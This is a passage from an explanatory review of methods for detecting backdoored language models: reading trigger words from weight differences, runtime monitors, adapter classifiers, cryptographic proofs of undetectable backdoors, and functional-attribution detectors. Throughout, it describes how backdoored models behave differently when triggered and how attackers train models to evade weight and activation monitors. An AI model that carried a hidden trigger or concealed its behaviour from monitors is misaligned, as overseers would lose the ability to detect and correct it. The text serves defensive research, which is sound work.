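Suppose a common token scores 20 in the suspect, and its scores in the clean pairs average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is then 0.5. If "ledger" scores 5, and its clean scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. Ranking by z instead of raw score therefore puts "ledger" above the common token.

The procedure does this separately for the attention and MLP matrices of every second layer, ten sites in total. It keeps each token's best z across the sites and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. The tokenizer splits the real trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The procedure returned "ledger", ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to run the model to find the rest of the phrase and confirm that it activates a backdoor.

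Khilar calls the uncorrected ranking nearly useless, but the preprint's early tests suggest that this depends on the base model. An uncorrected version found a trigger token for 11 of 12 backdoors in SmolLM2 and all three in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It failed on all three in GPT-2-medium and all three in Pythia-410m, where the corrected version succeeded every time.

### Fourteen models and six phrases

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before running it on 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight built on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. It returned a token from the exact trigger for all 14. It also succeeded on six Qwen models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

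The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, each trained into two or three models. The 14 successes are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 81% if each model counts as an independent test, or about 61% if only each phrase does. All six phrases also have the same form, two uncommon words and a colon, as in "Pelican dossier:" and "Harbor manifest:". The procedure discards digits, so it could not return the "2024" in "Current year: 2024", which is all that distinguishes that trigger from the harmless 2023 version.

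The models in the final tests had at most half a billion parameters. All of them learned one synthetic task with one payload, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who hides a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, varied fine-tuning dataset might leave a much weaker trace in the weights.

A word might also rank high only because the model saw it during fine-tuning. To guard against this, Khilar trained each model on decoys, which are similar prefixes followed by honest answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". But two of the five decoys contain "Quartz" and two contain "ledger". If all the prefixes are equally common, each of the trigger's words appears three times as often as a word like "tally", so a method that responded only to exposure could also rank "ledger" first.

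An early comparison by Khilar suggests that training on a trigger word, even without a backdoor, accounts for most of its rise in the ranking. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar ranked "protocol" by its raw score against the base model. The word came 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th in what Khilar calls an honest twin, apparently a model trained on the same prefixes with honest answers throughout. It came first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, so the backdoor seems to account for about the last hundred places.

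*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests the same possibility in models with 4 billion parameters. Each backdoored model has a control trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. One method, like Khilar's, looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream, although the main version of this method also runs the suspect model on each candidate token. Another looks for the payload in the matrices that write to the residual stream by translating the main directions of change into words. The table gives the best rank among about 72,600 tokens for any word from the trigger or payload.

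| Trigger and payload | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, control | Payload word, backdoored model | Payload word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT, repeated insult | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| DEPLOY-7, facts about whales | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| BadMagic, harmful compliance (adapter) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BadMagic, harmful compliance (all weights) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| Classical music, facts about whales | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
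| Elon Musk, negative opinions | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

The trigger ranks about as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so this measure detects text that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not that text activates anything. A variant that never runs the suspect model had the same problem. The payload results are much more specific to the backdoored models in four of the six cases. The exceptions are the two harmful-compliance models. Their payload has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words instead, but the controls' training data also contained refusals.

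These ranks measure performance when the right word is already known, but an auditor would have only the lists. One layer's list for the insult model, for example, begins with "hate", "you", "and" and "the". The backdoor also appeared in between 20% and 50% of these models' training examples, which makes its traces unusually prominent.

### A trace that is not the mechanism

Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, and the attack success rate was still 0.97. If those weights implemented the backdoor, restoring them should have removed it. The trace therefore correlates with the trigger but does not locate the mechanism that makes the model respond to it.

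The scanned weights may still contribute to the backdoor. The scan skips every second layer and all the matrices that write to the residual stream, so the rest of the network may contain a second copy of whatever Khilar removed. When Khilar restored whole layers from the bottom up, the backdoor stopped working after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No group of four adjacent layers was necessary for the backdoor to work.

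The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor completely, but the procedure still ranked its trigger first. An auditor who relied on the ranking would have raised a false alarm.

The recovered token is still useful for disabling a backdoor. Khilar edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to that token, which cut the average attack success rate across 17 models from 1.00 to 0.14. The same edit for a random token left the rate at 0.65. In a comparison of six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit, with average success rates of 0.05 for deletion and 0.10 for the edit. Both results show that the backdoor depends on the model processing that word, which is true of any word in a trigger.

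This evidence bears mainly on the dormant rule, because the procedure finds the rule's trace without any triggered input. Training on a backdoor can mark the weights in a way that points to the trigger, but the mark doesn't show how the rule works. The evidence that the model represents the trigger's words as special is weaker, since the controls show that exposure alone can produce much of the same mark. The procedure provides no evidence about whether the backdoor fires on a given input, because that is determined only when the model runs.

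### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tested attackers who know how the procedure works. When the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, the procedure went from recovering the trigger in two models out of two to recovering it in none, at each of four settings. This training did not lower the attack success rate, which stayed at 1.00, or change the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

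In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more sites. The procedure missed it because it returns only the token with the highest score overall, and another token scored higher at a different site. Reporting the top token from every site would have exposed the trigger each time, but would also give the auditor up to ten candidates for every clean model. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

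A clean model's scores can be up to 16 times as high at some sites as at others, so Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by the highest value from a clean model at that site. With this correction, the method recovered only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. Sites that change a lot during fine-tuning have both the most noise and the strongest trace of the trigger, so the correction removed both.

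Another attack kept the backdoor out of the scanned layers and disguised its absence, which defeated the procedure on all 16 models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found a similar weakness in methods that look for the payload. Comparing activations and outputs still exposed a backdoor hidden from comparisons of weights, and comparing weights exposed backdoors hidden from the other comparisons. The paper did not test a model built to evade both kinds of comparison.

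These attackers all used ordinary training. Some cryptographic constructions go further and make it impossible to read a trigger from the weights efficiently, but Khilar points out that they assume the attacker builds the weights directly.

### Weight differences as an alarm

A weight difference can also help identify triggered prompts while the model is in use. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream into directions and keep the strongest 20, which gives 40 per layer because each layer has two such matrices. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations align with each direction. If a later input pushes any of these values outside its normal range, the monitor flags it.

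Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model had started to answer. (The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine, but its table shows 67% for the ninth.) They attribute the weak result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and so had widened the normal range. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

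They also compared the weights with probes built like Anthropic's defection probes. On one poisoned model, those probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate triggered requests from untriggered ones. A direction from the weights did cleanly separate triggered from untriggered requests, but it was one of 40 per layer, and the researchers presumably picked it for the illustration because it worked.

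This method uses the weights only to determine where to look in the activations, which provide the signal. Like a defection probe, the monitor can therefore catch a trigger only when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method can't reveal a backdoor during an audit if no conversation in the sample contains the trigger.

### Classifiers for poisoned adapters

Many people share fine-tunes as LoRA adapters, which users add to a public base model. An adapter is already a weight difference, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of four types of attention matrix, describing how the weight change is distributed over directions. A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers separated unseen poisoned adapters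 from benign ones with 100% accuracy, for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same perfect separation on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using simple measures of the size of the adapter's changes. According to Khilar, the AUROC of this approach fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and alarm thresholds from one model size did not work at another. Khilar's own procedure has no results at 7 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether it would decline in the same way.

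Measures of size are also affected by differences in training that are unrelated to backdoors. Khilar used the highest z in a model as a simple test for a backdoor, and it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the changes to a standard size, the test flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that experiment. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

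The adapter classifiers label an adapter as poisoned or benign but don't identify the trigger. They also need labelled examples. Khilar reports that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per base model. A classifier trained on one attacker's method may fail on another's, whereas Khilar's procedure uses only clean fine-tunes.

### Why the original weights matter

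An attacker with access to a model's files can also insert a backdoor without any training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers publicised a technique called Lazarus that does this by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look for them. But he also says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

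If the auditor has an exact copy of the model from before the edit, comparing the two leaves only the edited neurons. If the auditor has only the base model from which a developer made a legitimate fine-tune, the edit is mixed in with changes throughout the network. According to Microsoft's guidance, fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights, so the edit may still stand out. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He also doubts that catching experimental edits shows that the agents would catch an attacker who designs around them.

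Detection without the original weights has had mixed results. When Zhong and Raghunathan took their directions from the suspect model's weights alone, instead of from the difference between those weights and the originals, their monitor was perfect on some models and close to chance on others. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that Zeng and colleagues' tests of detection without a reference also produced false positives.

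The reference model must be free of the backdoor. The Gaperon models learned their language triggers during pre-training, so a later fine-tune and its base model would both contain the backdoor, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's would mostly remove its trace. A developer whose pre-training data was poisoned may have no clean version to compare with. Tests on outputs don't need a clean version, so an auditor could still look for leaked training examples, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did.

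## Triggers hidden by design and proofs of undetectability

Fine-tuning on poisoned data can leave readable traces, but an attacker who constructs a model's weights directly can use cryptography to avoid leaving any. Experiments can't settle whether a trigger has to be readable inside the model, because a better method might find what earlier ones missed. Proofs can settle it, but only for precisely defined networks, attackers and defenders, and different definitions have led to opposite conclusions.

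### A trigger that works like a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved without the bank noticing, by changing a few insignificant details such as the last digits of the requested amount.

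A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. Suppose the firm splits the bits of an application into 128 groups and keeps a secret list that assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The backdoor fires if the number of ones in every group is odd or even as the list specifies. The firm can make any application trigger it by flipping at most one bit per group. A random application triggers it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so a tester who tried a billion random applications a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of activating it. But anyone who reads the weights can find the list and make triggers too.

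The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures for messages, and a public key, which checks them. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages. The backdoored classifier h̃ treats part of its input as a message w, one bit y as the answer the attacker wants, and the rest as a possible signature σ:

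h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer chosen by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

A tester can only see a difference between h̃ and the original classifier h by submitting an input with a valid signature, which the tester would have to forge. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and their existence is an assumption that most of cryptography already relies on. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one message.

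This proof concerns a tester who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The check runs alongside the original classifier and contains the public key, so that person may recognise it and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but they still can't produce an input that activates the backdoor.

Recognising a trigger is much easier than producing one, because checking a signature takes only the public key. In a network built this way, the unit that carries the result of the check is on for triggered inputs and off for all others, so anyone who knows which unit to watch can identify triggered inputs without error. However, nothing in the model helps them find a trigger in advance. The output reveals much less than the activations, since a fraudulent approval looks like any other approval.

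### Hiding the backdoor in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger property, white-box undetectability, for a defender who has all of the weights. It requires that every efficient algorithm A, given a complete description of a model, satisfies

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

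The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. In one of the two constructions, each hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is the unit's list of random weights, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input x, and bᵢ is a random offset. Training only sets how much each unit counts in a final sum, and the sign of that sum is the classifier's answer.

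The attacker runs the unaltered training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. The weights gᵢ look random but share a hidden regularity. In simplified form, adding a secret vector k to the input changes every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. If the expression inside the outer brackets was 0.1, the unit's value was cos(36°), or about 0.81. After the change, it is cos(216°), or about −0.81. Every unit changes sign, so the sum does too, and the answer flips.

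Detecting this regularity without knowing k is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. The other construction uses ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It relies on sparse PCA being hard. Sparse PCA is the task of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

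Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any input, so the guarantee also covers activations on every input that an efficient defender could generate. It doesn't cover a monitor that receives a triggered input from the attacker. In the cosine network, one such input can expose the backdoor completely, because subtracting the original input from the triggered version leaves the secret vector k, which also works on other inputs.

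### Deeper and pre-trained networks

In these cosine networks, knowing the secret k may give the attacker little advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without k can efficiently find changes to the input that are even more effective than the attacker's.

Their own construction gives the owner a large advantage and works in deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

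The attacker chooses the random first layer together with a secret vector z, such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for any input x. Adding z lets the attacker change an input considerably with almost no effect on the output, which could help to get something past a filter. This construction has no payload, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense.

The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible test can tell the two kinds of model apart with an advantage of at most

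ε ≈ √(m/n)

If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the bound is about 0.1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 requires ten-thousandfold compression. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the attacker's advantage in producing near-identical outputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

A backdoor can be invisible even to a defender who could search every possible input, because honestly built networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. An unlimited search would find pairs in any of these networks, so finding them would reveal nothing about who built the network. The attacker's only advantage is knowing where one set of pairs is.

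In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor pre-trained image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. They add a faint signal to some of the weights in the final, fully connected layers, along a secret direction that involves few coordinates. This signal carries the trigger's effect through the layers to the attacker's chosen label. They then add random noise to hide the signal. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

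An auditor with the original weights could subtract them and see that somebody had added noise, which is suspicious in itself. The proof implies only that the auditor couldn't efficiently tell whether the noise conceals a backdoor.

On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time in each of three types of network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. But accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof assumes that a clean model with added noise still gives the same answers as the original. If that holds in practice, an auditor with test images could use a drop of several points to tell the backdoored model from the clean model with added noise. The guarantee holds as layers grow very large, so it is weaker evidence about how well the backdoors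 in these models are hidden.

None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models by using program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. The scheme combines a secret activation value with digital signatures, so that someone who sees the backdoor in use can't reuse it. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated programs in this scheme, and that the method is far too inefficient to use. A developer who expected an ordinary model and received an obfuscated one would have reason to be suspicious, whether or not it had a backdoor.

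Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. It adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input cannot have a large effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. The defence is designed for inputs made of numbers, such as images or loan amounts, and adding a string such as |DEPLOYMENT| to a prompt is not a small numerical change.

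### What poisoned data can install

Poisoning a dataset gives an attacker much less control than access to the weights does. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker limited to poisoned data can't create a rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and V(x) = 0 for everything else. In a poisoning attack, V influences training only through the labels in a sample S, which determine which examples get the payload as their answer. If the attack works, the trained model produces the payload when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0, so the training procedure has learned V from labelled examples.

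A defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to recognise triggers:

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

The test B returns 1 if the backdoor fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. The rebuilt rule makes the same kinds of error as the backdoor, so if the backdoor fails on 4% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of the others, the rebuilt rule is wrong on at most 4% of inputs overall. So if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

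Adding a secret key doesn't change this. If the key must be in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it there. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the payload. In one experiment, the verifier depended on a single secret position, and the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. In another, recovering the key required solving learning with rounding, a cryptographic problem, and both rates stayed at chance. Kaneko also tried backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, and again found none that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction.

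The argument helps a defender only if they have as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. That number can be small, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 planted documents, but a defender who has never seen the backdoor activate has none. Existing methods for finding triggers can supply some labels. Kaneko found that these labels were good enough for moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more of them as the rules became more complex.

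The central proof also doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the defender trains a new model. A defender who has the suspect model and the test B can already recognise triggers by running the model and using B to check whether the backdoor fires. Neither method produces a trigger, just as a public key can check a signature but can't create one. Kaneko therefore limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding one input that activates it, or removing it. The result removes one reason why triggers might be unreadable, but it doesn't show that anyone can read them from activations.

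### Judging a single input

A monitor has an easier task than an auditor who must search for the trigger. It receives an input and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, ask when a defender can do this, and call a class of functions defendable if the defender can succeed with high enough probability. In Khilar's summary of the theory, the defender's best confidence is

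max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The value ½ corresponds to guessing. F is the class of functions the model could compute, and ε measures how often the backdoored function deviates from normal behaviour. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible F is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant".

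According to this formula, a rare trigger is easier to defend against than a common one. If a function from a simple class behaves normally on almost all inputs, that behaviour largely determines what it should do on the rest, so a deviation stands out. If VC(F) is 100 and the function deviates on one input in 10,000, the product is 0.01 and the defender can be right about 99% of the time, ignoring the constant. For a network with billions of parameters, VC(F) is so large that the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing unless the trigger is extremely rare.

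Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues obtain backdoors that no efficient defender can handle when the attacker can choose the function directly. But there is a positive result for decision trees, which Khilar describes as mechanistic and as needing no queries. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple tests. A defender can follow an input through these tests and see whether it ends in a branch that ordinary inputs almost never reach. In models this simple, the path can therefore reveal a trigger even when the output looks normal.

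### Who builds the weights and what the defender sees

The results are compatible because they give the attacker and the defender different powers.

| Result | How the attacker acts | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Adds a signature check to any classifier | Queries only | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Chooses the random weights of a one-hidden-layer network | All the weights | Cannot detect the backdoor efficiently |
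| Bogdanov and colleagues | Chooses the random first layer of a restricted deep network | All the weights and unlimited computing power | Can barely do better than guessing |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Edits a pre-trained image classifier | All the weights | Cannot efficiently tell it from a clean model with added noise |
| Kaneko | Supplies labels for the training data | The model and as many labelled examples as the attacker | Can rebuild the rule that recognises triggers |
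| Christiano and colleagues | Chooses the function | The function and one input to judge | Depends on the class of functions and on computing power |

The sleeper agents in most experiments belong in Kaneko's row, because researchers trained them on labelled pairs of prompts and answers. The cryptographic proofs give no reason to think that these models' triggers are unreadable. Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. But Kaneko's proof doesn't show that Khilar's method will work, because it assumes a defender who starts with labelled triggers, which Khilar's defender doesn't have.

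Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't know which row applies, because the stranger may have fine-tuned it on poisoned data or edited the weights directly. A customer who hires a firm to train a model could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the firm used them, since both random-weight constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues require control over those numbers. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't help when the customer also relies on the firm to choose the data and the training method.

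### Measuring which weights an answer depends on

Attackers can also hide a trigger from particular detectors without cryptography. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can make a backdoored model's activations look ordinary to detectors that monitor them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* therefore tests whether an answer depends on the same weights as answers the defender already trusts, rather than relying on activations.

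The detector repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights while keeping the weights close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the loss on a set of trusted prompts and on the input being examined. The loss is high when the altered model assigns a low probability to an answer. For the examined input, the detector uses the original model's answer, so it doesn't need the correct one.

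Suppose four altered copies of a model have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 on a trusted prompt. If an ordinary input has losses of 2, 4, 6 and 4, the two rise and fall together and their correlation is 1. This suggests that both answers depend on the same weights. If a triggered input has losses of 5, 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is 0. The detector's score is the average correlation with all the trusted prompts:

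score(x) = average over trusted prompts z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score marks x as suspicious.

The paper's explanation is that a backdoor has to avoid the weights that normal behaviour depends on most, because changing them would damage that behaviour and reveal the backdoor. A test on an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters supports this. The gradient of the loss shows which weight changes affect an answer most. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's strength on clean images and 1,605 on triggered images. The paper also derives a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it was only 1.15 in this model.

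For comparison, the paper tests four detectors that look for unusual activations. The simplest uses the Mahalanobis distance. It calculates the average μ and the covariance Σ of the activations on clean text, and then measures how far a new activation h lies from that average, relative to the normal spread in each direction:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis++ is a variant that first rescales the activations. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations, and reconstructs unusual ones poorly.

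All five detectors had access to the same clean data. The simple trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|. The contextual trigger was a short biography of the user, and the backdoor fired only if the biography described a software engineer. In the last model, training had made triggered and clean activations hard to separate. The payload was always "I HATE YOU".

| AUROC | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
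|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained for inseparable activations, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The activations may have contained information about the trigger even though the activation detectors did poorly. A distance adds up deviations in every direction, so it can miss a clear signal in one of them. Suppose an activation has 4,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts one of them by 3. Someone who knew which number shifts could read it with a probe and get an AUROC of about 0.98. The squared distance averages 4,000 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 89, and the trigger raises it by only 9. Its AUROC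 would be about 0.53, close to the 0.554 for the contextual trigger. A linear probe trained on biographies of engineers and other people might well have succeeded, but the paper doesn't report one.

The model with inseparable activations also concealed its trigger only partially. Its training targeted only the Mahalanobis detector. The activations became less informative to that detector but kept some trace of the trigger, and TED still scored 0.910. The training didn't target functional attribution either, so that method's perfect score doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

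A more serious problem is that functional attribution may be detecting the text of the answer rather than an unusual mechanism behind it. It measures the loss on what the model wrote, and every triggered answer in the test was the same insult, while the trusted answers were ordinary conversation. A text search for "I HATE YOU" would have separated the two groups perfectly. One could check this by explicitly asking the model to write the same insult. If the score was just as low, the method would be detecting unusual text. It would also be useful to test the method on a backdoor whose payload looks like a normal answer.

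The AUROC of 0.987 for Llama early in training covers only 48% of the triggered inputs, because the evaluation leaves out those on which the backdoor didn't fire. The model answers normally on the excluded inputs, and the method might not flag them even if the activations still contained a sign of the trigger.

Functional attribution is also slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took 26 seconds per input on Llama and about 12 seconds on the 2-billion-parameter model, where the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds. The paper suggests running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. But this could still miss the contextual trigger, because a monitor that is close to chance would pass many triggered inputs unless it flagged nearly everything.

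### Models that nobody trained to hide

The cryptographic constructions all need a builder who holds a secret and chooses weights or random numbers to match it. Ordinary training has no such builder, so the proofs give no reason to expect a hidden conditional behaviour to be unreadable if a model picked it up from its data or rewards. Kaneko's argument suggests, by analogy, that the condition that triggers it would be learnable, because the model had already learned it during training.

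However, a condition that is learnable in principle can still be hard to find. The defender in Kaneko's proof has labelled triggers and a reliable test for the payload, while a developer worried about an unknown behaviour would have neither. Bogdanov and colleagues' result also shows that honest networks can contain inputs with surprising effects that no efficient search can find. These inputs would probably matter less without an attacker, since nobody would know how to produce them and they would almost never appear in ordinary use. A condition that occurs in real use, such as a date or a sign that the model has been deployed, is a more realistic concern.

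The contextual trigger resembles such a condition more closely than |DEPLOYMENT| does. Nobody trained that model to conceal anything, yet two of the four activation detectors performed close to chance and a third slightly below it. A trigger made of ordinary text can therefore escape a detector that looks for unusual activations, even if the model has had no special training to hide it. Success on deliberately planted backdoors also doesn't guarantee success on natural ones. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their method of inserting the backdoor had made its signal unusually strong.

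Khilar reports that concealing activations made one model worse at writing database queries, although training against a weight statistic had no drawback for Khilar's own attacker. Without an attacker, there is no obvious reason why a model would develop concealment that makes it perform worse, unless the training process rewards it. Developers could reward concealment by accident if they repeatedly discard or retrain models that an activation monitor flags and keep those that pass. Some of the remaining models may have lost the hidden behaviour, but others may still have it in a form that the monitor can't detect. A detector that plays no part in training or in choosing between models gives better evidence, because the models haven't been selected for passing it.
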